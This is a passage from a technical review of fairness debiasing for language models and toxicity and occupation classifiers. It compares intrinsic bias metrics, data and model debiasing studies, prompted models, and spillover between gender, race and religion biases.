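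Debiasing the language model would be more convenient. Many developers build classifiers on the same few pretrained models, so removing stereotypes from those models once could make all the classifiers fairer, without needing group labels for each new dataset. For this to work, an intrinsic metric has to show reliably whether the stereotypes are gone, and the stereotypes have to be a cause of the classifiers' errors. Both assumptions have held up poorly in experiments.

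### Measuring stereotypes inside a language model

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, looks at the directions of words' representations. For each word x, such as "nurse", it calculates

s(x) = average cos(x, female words) − average cos(x, male words)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two representations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. It then compares s for stereotypically female words with s for stereotypically male ones. Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.5 to female words and 0.3 to male words, and "engineer" has 0.2 and 0.4. Their values are 0.2 and −0.2, a difference of 0.4. Papers usually report an effect size, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation, so 0 means no measured stereotype.

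StereoSet uses sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. For "His sister is ___ at mathematics", the options might be "hopeless" (the stereotype), "brilliant" (its opposite) and "wooden" (which makes no sense). The bias score is the share of sentences for which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, so 0.5 means no overall preference. The senseless option tests whether the model still favors meaningful sentences, because a model that chose at random would also score 0.5.

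CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "Women can't read maps" and "Men can't read maps". The metric hides the shared words one at a time and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them. The score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, so 0.5 means no overall preference.

These scores are fragile. Elsafoury and colleagues, who compared methods for each source of bias in a 2023 study, could not reproduce the published StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores because a newer version of the software library gave different results. They also cite a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues, which found that such metrics rest on unstated assumptions and that it is often unclear what they measure.

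Which methods appear to work also depends on the metric. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) applied three methods to the large version of BERT. The first, SentDebias, is the projection method described earlier. The second uses a BERT model pretrained with CDA. The third, Context-debias, retrains the model so that words like "nurse" have representations at right angles to those of gender words.

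They measured the results with SEAT and with LPBS, the log probability bias score. LPBS uses a template such as "___ is a doctor" to measure how much the word "doctor" changes the model's probabilities for "he" and "she". They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the representations of male and female words apart, and then had it guess the gender associated with words like "nurse" and "engineer". An accuracy of 50% would mean the probe could not recover the stereotypes. The probe's confidence is the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5.

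| Method | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.16 |
| SentDebias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.02 |
| CDA in pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.16 |

Context-debias removed most of the bias measured by SEAT but increased the bias measured by LPBS, while SentDebias removed none of the bias on SEAT and more than half on LPBS. The probe results suggest why a good score can mislead. After SentDebias, the probe's confidence was almost zero, but it was still right for about 76% of the words. The stereotypes were weaker but still present in the model, and a classifier trained on top of it can recover a weak signal by giving it a large weight.

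Elsafoury and colleagues also found that SentDebias did not change SEAT scores in any of the three models they tested. One likely reason is that SentDebias corrects the model's output but not its inner layers, so a metric computed from the uncorrected representations will not reflect the change.

In Elsafoury and colleagues' study, SentDebias did change CrowS-Pairs scores, but not always for the better. Using it against racial bias lowered BERT's score for race from 0.581 to 0.398. They count every fall as an improvement, but 0.398 is further from 0.5 and means that the model usually rates the counter-stereotyped sentence as more likely. Reducing one bias could also increase another. Using SentDebias against religious bias in ALBERT raised its score for race from 0.513 to 0.660.

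Agreement between intrinsic metrics may depend more on how researchers built them than on the model. *Thesis Distillation* (Elsafoury, 2023) describes a newer metric, closer to the task, that uses pairs of profane and pleasant sentences to test whether a model associates groups with profanity. Its scores correlated positively with those of CrowS-Pairs, but the two metrics have the same design. For older word embeddings, a related metric that compares identity terms with swear words correlated negatively with four established metrics of gender and racial bias.

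### Six treatments of the same classifiers

Elsafoury and colleagues made the broadest comparison of debiasing the model with debiasing the data. They trained the standard versions of ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on 40% of about 400,000 comments from Civil Comments (Jigsaw) that people had labelled for identity. They compared comments that mention women with those that mention men, Black or Asian people with white people, and Muslims or Jews with Christians. Three models and three protected attributes make nine cases.

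They tried these treatments:

- Projection before training: remove the bias directions from the language model with SentDebias, then fine-tune it on the comments.
- Projection after training: fine-tune the model first, then remove the directions.
- Rebalanced labels: add reworded copies of toxic comments until about half of each group's comments are toxic.
- Swapped data: apply CDA, so that all groups within a protected attribute appear in the same sentences.
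- Rebalanced and swapped data together.
- Projection before training, combined with rebalanced and swapped data.

The table shows the number of cases in which the TPR, FPR and AUC gaps all shrank, and the number in which none grew. Without debiasing, the AUC was between 0.830 and 0.851.

| Treatment | All three gaps shrank | No gap grew | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection before training | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0.829 to 0.856 |
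| Projection after training | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.421 to 0.561 |
| Rebalanced labels | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0.816 to 0.842 |
| Swapped data | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 0.837 to 0.873 |
| Rebalanced and swapped data | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0.803 to 0.825 |
| All of these except projection after training | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0.791 to 0.842 |

Only swapping both narrowed the gaps in most cases and raised the AUC of all three models. The largest change was in RoBERTa's TPR gap for religion, which fell from 16.0 to 0.3 percentage points. Projection before training lowered that gap only to 10.0 points, and rebalancing lowered it to 7.1. Swapping widened a gap in two cases, both involving race.

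Projection before training had small, inconsistent effects. It narrowed all three gaps for religion in RoBERTa but widened all three for religion in BERT. Adding it to rebalanced and swapped data did not help overall either, as it reduced the number of cases in which no gap widened from eight to six.

Projection after training ruined the classifiers, although the first column makes it look like the second-best treatment. After projection to remove racial bias, ALBERT had an AUC of 0.421, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. Most of these classifiers flagged almost everything or almost nothing, so their TPRs and FPRs were nearly the same for every group. Elsafoury and colleagues call the apparent gains in fairness "misleading".

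They explain the collapse by saying that the projection removed information about toxicity along with the bias. This is plausible given how SentDebias finds its directions. If a trained classifier gives the Muslim and Christian versions of a sentence different toxicity scores, the difference between their representations probably lies partly along the direction that separates toxic from harmless comments. Removing that direction takes away information the classifier needs. If the projection is applied before training, the classifier can still learn to use other directions.

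### How well the comparison supports its conclusions

Elsafoury and colleagues measured fairness on 55,476 comments that they had balanced with the same kind of swapped copies as the training data. Elsafoury later acknowledged that swapped training data may have worked best because the test data were swapped too. Such a test set, like the Dutch templates discussed earlier, cannot pick up indirect cues, so a good result on it is weaker evidence of fairness on real comments.

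Balancing the test set changed the gaps even before any debiasing. The table shows the gaps for the same RoBERTa classifier on the original and the balanced test set. TPR and FPR gaps are in percentage points.

| Gap | Original test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, TPR | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Gender, FPR | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gender, AUC | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Race, TPR | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| Race, FPR | 1.4 | 0.3 |
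| Race, AUC | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Religion, TPR | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Religion, FPR | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Religion, AUC | 0.037 | 0.027 |

Across the three models, 19 of the 27 gaps shrank and eight grew. RoBERTa's main problem appears to be race on the original test set but religion on the balanced one. Elsafoury and colleagues consider the balanced set more reliable, partly because the three metrics agree better on it. For instance, the correlation between the FPR and TPR gaps rose from −0.37 to 0.59. But the metrics may agree because the balanced set removes differences that some of them would otherwise detect. That set tests only whether the classifier reacts to the name of the group.

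Swapping the group named in a toxic comment can also change the comment's meaning, as with "That's so gay". Elsafoury and colleagues argue that such asymmetric counterfactuals hardly affect their data, since toxic and harmless comments about each group share most of their frequent nouns and adjectives. But a list of ten frequent words is weak evidence for that. The list for toxic comments about Muslims includes "terrorists", which is not in the list for harmless comments, and a remark that depends on this stereotype changes its meaning when "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians".

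The rebalancing treatment was also not a fair test of balancing in general. The toxic share of the comments ranged from about 5% to 27%, depending on the group, and rebalancing raised it to about 50% for every group, so the classifiers flagged more comments, including more harmless ones. Reweighting by the formula given earlier would have equalised the groups' toxic shares without changing the overall share. The poor result may therefore come from the higher toxic share rather than the balancing.

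Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that overamplification is the most harmful source of bias, because swapping was meant to remove it. They measure overamplification by counting the examples for each group. Swapping equalises these counts, but it also equalises the share of each group's examples that are toxic, which they use to measure selection bias. The experiment therefore supports swapping as a method but cannot show which source of bias swapping removed.

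Their correlations between bias and unfairness do not settle the matter either. For each model, they correlate three bias scores (for gender, race and religion) with three gaps. With only three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the 27 does, about as many as chance would produce, and it concerns representation bias. The scores for selection bias (0.027, 0.053 and 0.077) and overamplification (0.94, 0.97 and 1.0) are also almost perfectly correlated with each other. Any gap that correlates with one will therefore correlate with the other, so we cannot tell from these figures which source matters more.

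Some of the reported numbers conflict. Gender and race have the same difference in group size, 5,795 comments. Dividing it by the same maximum should give the same overamplification score, but the reported scores are 0.94 for gender and 0.97 for race. BERT's FPR gap for gender is 0.008 in one table and 0.09 in others. The second figure is probably a misprint for 0.009, since the other gaps differ between the tables by at most 0.001. If so, projection before training would have widened the gap to 0.011 instead of narrowing it.

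Averaging groups together may also hide bias. In the original test set, 27% of comments about Black people and 7% of comments about Asian people are toxic, compared with 20% of comments about white people. If a classifier flags too many harmless comments about Black people and too few comments about Asian people, the average can still be close to the rate for white people. Many of the gaps are also smaller than one percentage point, and the study doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

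Because of these problems, the case for swapped data is weaker than it looks from the counts. The results come from a revised version of the study, which *On the Sources of Bias in NLP Models* (Elsafoury, 2024) listed as under submission to a journal.

### Does a less stereotyped model give a fairer classifier?

Earlier studies mostly found little connection between bias in a model's representations and fairness in the finished system. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that intrinsic bias in older word embeddings did not correlate with bias in the systems built on them. Those embeddings give a word the same representation in every sentence, so the result might not have applied to BERT. But Kaneko and colleagues (2022) tested newer models and, according to Elsafoury and colleagues' summary, found no strong evidence that representation bias affects fairness in the finished system.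 Removing that bias did not consistently improve fairness either.

Steed and colleagues (2022) did find a positive correlation but questioned its cause. According to Elsafoury and colleagues, Steed's team argued that the same cultural patterns appear in the pretraining text and the task data. If both contain more hostile remarks about a group, the language model will have a stereotype and the classifier will make unfair errors, even if neither causes the other. If the stereotype were removed from the language model, the classifier could still learn it again from the task data.

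Elsafoury and colleagues believe that others missed the connection because they used unbalanced test sets or relied on a single metric. On their balanced set, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with all three gaps when the models and protected attributes were pooled. But this correlation is fragile. For the FPR gap, it is about 0.65 over the nine cases but falls to about 0.16 without RoBERTa's result for religion. Within BERT, the correlation with the FPR gap is negative (−0.54). Elsafoury later wrote that most such correlations in this line of work were not statistically significant.

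Changing the language model tests its effect more directly than correlation does, and Tokpo and colleagues changed the model and the data separately. They fine-tuned each version of BERT-large on the original task data and on data with swapped copies, including swapped first names. For Bias in Bios, they used the 14 occupations with the most uneven gender shares. The table gives the gaps between women and men in percentage points, with the margins of error they report from ten rounds of training and testing.

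| Method applied to the language model | Biographies, TPR gap, original data | Biographies, TPR gap, swapped data | Toxicity, FPR gap, original data | Toxicity, FPR gap, swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 ± 3 | 12.2 ± 2 | 11.8 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2 |
| Context-debias | 14.0 ± 3 | 12.2 ± 3 | 12.8 ± 4 | 4.9 ± 2 |
| SentDebias | 13.2 ± 2 | 12.1 ± 2 | 10.8 ± 3 | 4.5 ± 1 |
| CDA in pretraining | 13.2 ± 2 | 11.6 ± 2 | 11.4 ± 3 | 3.8 ± 2 |

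On the original data, none of the methods changed either gap by more than the margin of error. Context-debias had nearly eliminated the bias that SEAT measures, but both gaps were slightly larger with it. Swapping the task data cut the FPR gap for toxicity by almost half without any change to the language model. It barely changed the TPR gap for the biographies, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that swapping leaves indirect cues in place.

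Unlike Elsafoury and colleagues, Tokpo and colleagues did not balance their test data with swapped copies when measuring these gaps. This makes their toxicity result better evidence that swapping works on real comments. However, they kept only comments with a toxicity rating above 0.5 or exactly 0, which removed the borderline cases where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

Debiasing both the language model and the task data gave the smallest gaps. With CDA in both stages, the FPR gap for toxicity was 3.8 points, compared with 6.5 for swapped task data alone. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining the two, although this difference is little more than each figure's margin of error. Pretraining a language model on swapped text also takes far more computing power than swapping the task data.

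SentDebias did narrow the counterfactual gap without any change to the task data, from 5.1 to 0.7 points on the biographies and from 11.6 to 6.9 points on the toxicity data, where swapping the task data reduced it to 1.0. Tokpo and colleagues point out that in these classifiers SentDebias acts on the representation of the whole text just before the final decision, so it hardly counts as debiasing the language model. It can remove the direct effect of "he" and "she" at that point, but it left the TPR gap on the biographies almost unchanged.

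### Bias that remains behind fair predictions

Debiasing the task data can also leave gender information inside the model. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov tested whether that information could make a seemingly fair classifier biased again. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, using either the original data or one of three debiased versions. They subsampled one version and oversampled another to give each occupation equal numbers of women and men, and removed first names and words such as "she" and "husband" from the third.

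They then froze the language model and replaced only the last layer, which turns the internal representation into a prediction. They trained the new layer on the original, unbalanced data. If debiasing had removed the gender information from the representation, the new layer should have had little information from which to learn a bias.

They used a probe based on data compression to measure how much gender information was left. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the gender label of every biography to a receiver who already has the model's representations. The sender trains a probe on a small part of the data, uses it to predict the labels in the next part, and repeats this with more data each time. Better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to send the labels. The compression score is the number of bits needed without the representations divided by the number needed with them, so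 a score of 4 means the labels take a quarter as many bits to send.

The table also shows two measures of bias in the predictions, before and after retraining the last layer. The first is the correlation, across occupations, between the TPR gap and the share of women. A high correlation means that the classifier tends to favour whichever gender is more common in an occupation, but it does not measure the size of the gaps. The second is the sum of the FPR gaps over all occupations.

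| Training data | Compression | Correlation, before | Correlation, after | FPR gaps, before | FPR gaps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.073 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.068 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Subsampling made the predictions much fairer, but most of the bias returned when the last layer changed. The compression score was only slightly lower than for the original data, which was a sign that this could happen. Scrubbing removed much more of the gender information. It made the predictions only a little fairer, but that improvement lasted.

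Orgad and colleagues call the effect of subsampling primarily cosmetic. In another experiment, they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the last layer on subsampled data. The correlation fell to 0.15, lower than with full fine-tuning. The last layer alone can therefore make predictions look fair by not using the gender information that RoBERTa still contains.

The sufficiency gap, however, stayed low after retraining. Much like the precision gap, it measures whether a prediction such as "teacher" is equally trustworthy for women and men. Subsampling lowered it from 9.45 to 1.22, and it was 1.32 after retraining. The label "cosmetic" therefore fits the gaps in error rates better than it fits the sufficiency gap.

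A high compression score does not prove that a classifier is biased, either. A version of RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original data. Biographies contain words like "she", and even a random network passes on some of that information about gender. The score shows that this information is available to a later layer, which may not use it.

Compression nevertheless tracked unfair predictions better than CEAT, a relative of SEAT that uses words in natural sentences. Across the differently trained occupation classifiers, compression explained up to 35% of the variation in an extrinsic metric before retraining and up to 57% afterwards, while CEAT never explained more than 8%. Part of this advantage may come from the data, because Orgad and colleagues calculated compression on the same biographies as the extrinsic metrics but CEAT on unrelated text.

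The hidden information matters most if the model will be retrained. If a company deploys a classifier exactly as trained, its last layer does not change, so the fairer predictions from subsampling will remain on similar data. The risk arises when someone trains the debiased model for another task, assuming the bias is gone.

In one task, debiasing the data seems to have partly debiased the language model as well as the last layer. Orgad and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and compared its performance on stereotyped sentences, such as one with a male physician, and on counter-stereotyped ones. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data narrowed the difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After they retrained the final part of the model on the original data, the difference was 3.7 points, still well below the 6.1 points of the model that was never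 trained on swapped data. The compression score had also fallen, from 1.98 to 1.50.

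## Do gender, race and religion respond alike, and do prompted language models differ?

Gender, race and religion respond differently to debiasing, and which one improves most depends on the dataset, the metric and the model. Prompted language models also differ from BERT-sized classifiers. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for fairness makes them less sensitive to which group a text mentions, but it does not reliably equalise their errors across groups.

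In the broadest comparison, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six debiasing methods on BERT and RoBERTa, and three kinds of prompt on newer models, for gender, race and religion.

### Six methods on three attributes

They compared comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. They trained BERT and RoBERTa in four set-ups, one for each attribute and one for all three together. They tested six debiasing methods. Two balance the training data, one by group alone and the other by group and label. The others are CDA, attention entropy regularisation, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and causal debias, which trains the model to keep its predictions stable when features linked to the group change.

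The comments come from two versions of the Civil Comments collection, which Wang and colleagues call "Civil Comments" and "Jigsaw". Jigsaw released the second version for a 2019 competition. The Civil Comments test set has 2,000 comments for each race and gender and 1,000 for each religion. The Jigsaw test set has 400 for each race, 800 for each gender and 200 for each religion.

Their counterfactual gap averages absolute changes in probability, like that of Garg and colleagues. Their group metric, which they call a disparity, adds up each group's distance from the average of the groups. With two groups, this equals the ordinary gap. If the FPRs are 10% and 6%, each is two points from the average of 8%, so the disparity is 4 points. With three religions at 10%, 6% and 6%, the disparity is 5.3 points, so the figures for religion can be up to a third higher for the same spread.

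The table shows BERT's results on Civil Comments. Each cell gives race, gender and religion in that order, in percentage points.

| Method | Counterfactual gap | FPR disparity | False negative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 / 0.66 / 1.27 | 0.50 / 0.03 / 5.77 | 10.0 / 12.0 / 30.9 |
| Balanced groups | 3.79 / 0.42 / 2.01 | 0.25 / 1.73 / 11.53 | 10.5 / 5.4 / 30.3 |
| Balanced groups and labels | 4.43 / 0.98 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 0.99 / 3.09 | 10.6 / 7.3 / 33.1 |
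| CDA | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.90 | 5.88 / 2.00 / 5.67 | 18.5 / 7.6 / 24.1 |
| Dropout | 3.43 / 0.52 / 1.51 | 0.78 / 1.46 / 5.93 | 10.8 / 3.5 / 27.2 |
| Attention entropy | 2.95 / 0.67 / 1.58 | 0.99 / 0.10 / 4.99 | 11.7 / 7.1 / 26.5 |
| Causal debias | 3.83 / 0.48 / 2.10 | 3.90 / 0.46 / 8.82 | 8.0 / 10.7 / 30.5 |

Even before debiasing, which attribute has the worst problem depends on the metric. Race has the largest counterfactual gap, while religion has by far the largest false negative disparity.

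For race, CDA cut the counterfactual gap from 3.17 to 0.50 but raised the false positive disparity from 0.50 to 5.88 and the false negative disparity from 10.0 to 18.5. The identity terms that CDA neutralises may previously have offset other differences between comments about Black and white people.

This side effect varied by attribute. Across the four set-ups and two datasets, CDA widened the FPR disparity in all eight comparisons for race, four of eight for gender and one of eight for religion. This was the study's most consistent difference between attributes, but the comparisons are not independent because they share test comments.

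CDA was also the only method that lowered the counterfactual gap every time. Across all six methods, the gap on Civil Comments fell in 62.5% of the 24 cases for gender, 54% for religion and 33% for race. (The published scores give 50% for religion, one case fewer.) On Jigsaw it fell in 46% of cases for gender, 96% for religion and 50% for race. Gender therefore improved most often on Civil Comments and least often on Jigsaw, although both datasets are samples of the same collection. Causal debias was similarly unstable, lowering the gender gap in all four set-ups on Civil Comments and in none on Jigsaw.

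A tiny improvement counts the same as a large one in these percentages. On Jigsaw, the untreated counterfactual gaps for gender were only 0.30 to 0.36 points, so there was little to remove. Without CDA, the race gap on Civil Comments fell in only four of 20 cases.

Some of the changes in the group metrics are probably noise. All six methods lowered BERT's false negative disparity for gender on Civil Comments, and all six raised RoBERTa's. BERT started at 12.0 points and RoBERTa at 2.8, and 11 of the 12 debiased classifiers ended between 3.5 and 7.6. BERT's starting disparity may have been unusually high by chance, and RoBERTa's unusually low. Wang and colleagues also ranked their models by group disparities on a validation set (comments kept aside for choosing between models), but that ranking predicted the test set ranking no better than chance.

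### The earlier finding that gender is easier

Some evidence before this comparison suggested that gender bias was easier to reduce than other biases. Meade and colleagues surveyed debiasing methods for language models and concluded that the methods worked less consistently for biases other than gender. On StereoSet, four of five methods reduced BERT's preference for gender stereotypes, but only two did so for race. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference, INLP lowered BERT's gender score from 57.3% to 51.2% but raised its race score from 62.3% to 68.0%.

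Their other results do not fit this ranking. Four of five methods also reduced BERT's religious stereotypes on StereoSet. On SEAT, two of four methods reduced BERT's gender bias, three reduced its racial bias and all four reduced its religious bias. CDA raised the average SEAT effect size for gender from 0.62 to 0.72 but lowered it for religion from 0.49 to 0.34.

The tests for religion are also small. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 sentence pairs about it. SentDebias moved the religion score of GPT-2, an early text generator, from 62.9% to 35.2%, which is further from 50%. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs alone. The most consistent method they tested, Self-Debias, worked for gender, race and religion, but it only changes which words a model generates, so developers cannot use it to debias a trained classifier.

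### Three prompts for three attributes

Wang and colleagues also prompted three small language models (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, and Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion) to decide whether comments were toxic. They used the fairness instruction and few-shot examples described earlier, and a third prompt that asked the model to imagine a world without bias about the attribute.

The fairness instruction lowered the counterfactual gap and raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of model, attribute and dataset. For Llama and gender on Civil Comments, the gap fell from 2.94 to 1.13 points. Asking the models to imagine an unbiased world lowered the gap for religion every time, but for race and gender only with the larger Qwen model. The examples lowered every gap for Llama and raised every gap for both Qwen models, so their effect depended more on the model than on the attribute.

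Even with the fairness instruction, each prompted model had a larger counterfactual gap for gender than any of the untreated BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on the same dataset.

The instruction was less reliable on the group metrics. The FPR disparity fell in 15 of the 18 combinations, but the false negative disparity rose in 11. The largest increases were for religion on Jigsaw, as the table shows. Accuracy is in per cent and the other figures are in percentage points.

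| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Counterfactual gap | FPR disparity | False negative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, plain | 65.2 | 4.28 | 31.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3B, fairness instruction | 87.2 | 1.87 | 4.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 4B, plain | 77.3 | 3.67 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 4B, fairness instruction | 89.3 | 1.61 | 3.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 8B, plain | 56.5 | 5.52 | 18.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 8B, fairness instruction | 67.5 | 3.60 | 14.2 | 2.1 |

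This is probably because the instruction made the models flag fewer comments. A model that flags nearly everything has similar error rates for every group, as did the classifiers that projection ruined, and the differences appear only once it flags less. The other prompts fit this explanation. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the four with accuracy above 80% had false negative disparities of 23 to 36 points, and the eight less accurate ones had 2 to 17. The untreated BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which were about 90% accurate, had 22 to 47. Most of these figures depend on a few toxic comments, because there were only 200 comments per religion.

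One of the 56 older prompted models in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) is an extreme case of overflagging. It flagged comments mentioning Black and white people at rates only 1.0 point apart, but its accuracy was 29.7% on a test set in which 29.4% of comments were toxic. Flagging every comment would have given almost the same result.

Debiasing prompts look less reliable on other tasks. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several on question answering and on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and none reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and attributes. The biases of a pretrained model correlated with those of its prompted version, strongly for gender and moderately for religion. Earlier studies found only a weak link for BERT-sized classifiers. One reason for the difference may be that prompting involves no further training, so no task data replaces what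 the model learned before.

*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such prompts gave inconsistent results across settings, and that models were often poor at identifying bias. It also criticises the metrics used to judge the prompts. Wang and colleagues found lower counterfactual gaps on a different task, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they are a reason not to expect the same benefit elsewhere.

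Mentioning an attribute in the prompt for another purpose can also change the labels. In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), researchers told models to play an annotator with a given identity while labeling tweets. Switching GPT-4o's role from Muslim to not Muslim changed 8.5% of its labels, while switching from female to not female changed 4.8%. Some of these changes may be random, as in the study of emergency patients described earlier.

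### Gender in current prompted models

The most recent test found the clearest gap for women and no comparable gap for Black people or Muslims. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences, with 421 templates that name each of seven groups in turn.

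All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 missed a larger share of hateful sentences about women than of the same sentences about the other groups, by 8.3 percentage points. This difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 also missed a larger share of the sentences about immigrants, by 2.9 points. For the remaining combinations of group and model, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

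The models' stated reasons also differed by target group. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women, it gave a reason of this kind but cited the protected group when explaining its decision on at least one other version of the template. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but Wang and Song argue that they still show the model's stated standard.

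They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet the excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points with Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 with DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. A more explicit prompt can also harm a group it leaves out. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, with its output citing that omission.

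GLM's apparent bias against Black people came mostly from differences in the test sentences used for each group. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people than for other groups, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

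All four models come from Chinese developers, and short templates are easier to classify than real comments. The study still shows that a model can have high overall accuracy and a large gap for one group, and that defining the task more clearly may not close that gap.

### Finding biased predictions

If no method works reliably, a developer could try to find and review the biased predictions. Wang and colleagues tested whether input explanations, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, can help find them. For each comment, they took the largest contribution of any identity term and compared it with the counterfactual gap.

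The simplest method, occlusion, removes a word and measures how much the predicted probability changes. For BERT and race, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the counterfactual gap. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the best methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's representation, reached about 0.32. The average gap was 5.02 points in the half of Qwen's 4,000 race predictions with the highest scores and 0.09 points in the other half.

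Asking the model directly whether stereotypes had influenced its answers worked much worse. Qwen flagged only 86 of its 4,000 answers, and those had a smaller average gap than the rest (0.065 points against 2.59). The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, which had a larger average gap than the rest (4.42 points against 2.35). The fairness instruction reduced Qwen's counterfactual gap even though the model could barely detect the bias in its own answers.

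Explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring the counterfactual gap directly on a validation set predicted the test-set ranking better. For the prompted models it predicted the ranking perfectly, but each model had only four prompts to rank. Debiasing changes how a model uses words, which may make its explanations hard to compare with another model's. The explanations also could not predict group disparities, which is unsurprising because they covered only identity terms. For the same reason, using them to find biased predictions would miss bias from dialect or indirect cues.

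Explanations can also serve as a training penalty that discourages the classifier from relying on identity terms. With one such penalty for race, BERT's false negative disparity fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points and its accuracy from 79.0% to 78.0%. In a version tuned for false positive rate disparity, however, that disparity rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points. Across the penalties tested, false negative disparities fell for all three attributes, while the counterfactual gap fell mainly for race. For gender, penalising only the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" worked about as well as penalising a full list of 222 words per gender.

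### Does reducing one bias increase another?

A developer who reduces gender bias may make racial or religious bias worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested ten language models for this spillover. They applied four debiasing methods to one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four kinds with StereoSet. The study measured stereotypes in language models, not classification errors.

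Their main score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S)/50

where S is StereoSet's bias score as a percentage, and L is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the senseless one. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72.

Debiasing significantly improved the score for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, and significantly worsened the scores for the other biases in 31.5% of the comparisons. Targeting race, for example, lowered the average score for profession by 3.2 points.

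The score can fall even when a model stereotypes less. If debiasing moves the model above from S = 60 to S = 55 but reduces L from 90 to 75, its score falls to 67.5. Targeting race lowered even the race score, by 1.7 points on average, and targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.2. Some of the apparent spillover is therefore probably general damage to the model. But when Chand and colleagues looked at stereotyping alone, they found many cases in which one bias fell and another rose.

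Religion showed both the largest benefits and the largest harms from methods aimed at other biases. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion together with ethnicity and gender. But their test had only 78 examples about religion, against 976 about race, so one changed answer moves the stereotype percentage for religion by 1.3 points.

The prompt that asked for unbiased answers reduced the targeted stereotypes in 45% of runs. The most successful method, which edits a small part of the model's weights, did so in 72.5%, but its results varied the most. These figures count any fall in S as a success, even one that takes it well below 50.

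*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that the best method can depend on the attribute. Changing the internal features that contributed most to a model's output reduced gender and racial bias by 6% to 34% but increased bias about education by 75.5%. Choosing features by their correlation with education, rather than by their contribution to the output, reduced education bias by 30.7%.

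Debiasing for several attributes at once may avoid some of these side effects. *RobustDebias* (2026) evaluates its method on CrowS-Pairs, which is also a test of stereotypes. It reports that the method scored best or second-best for every attribute it covered, and that adding more attributes did no harm.

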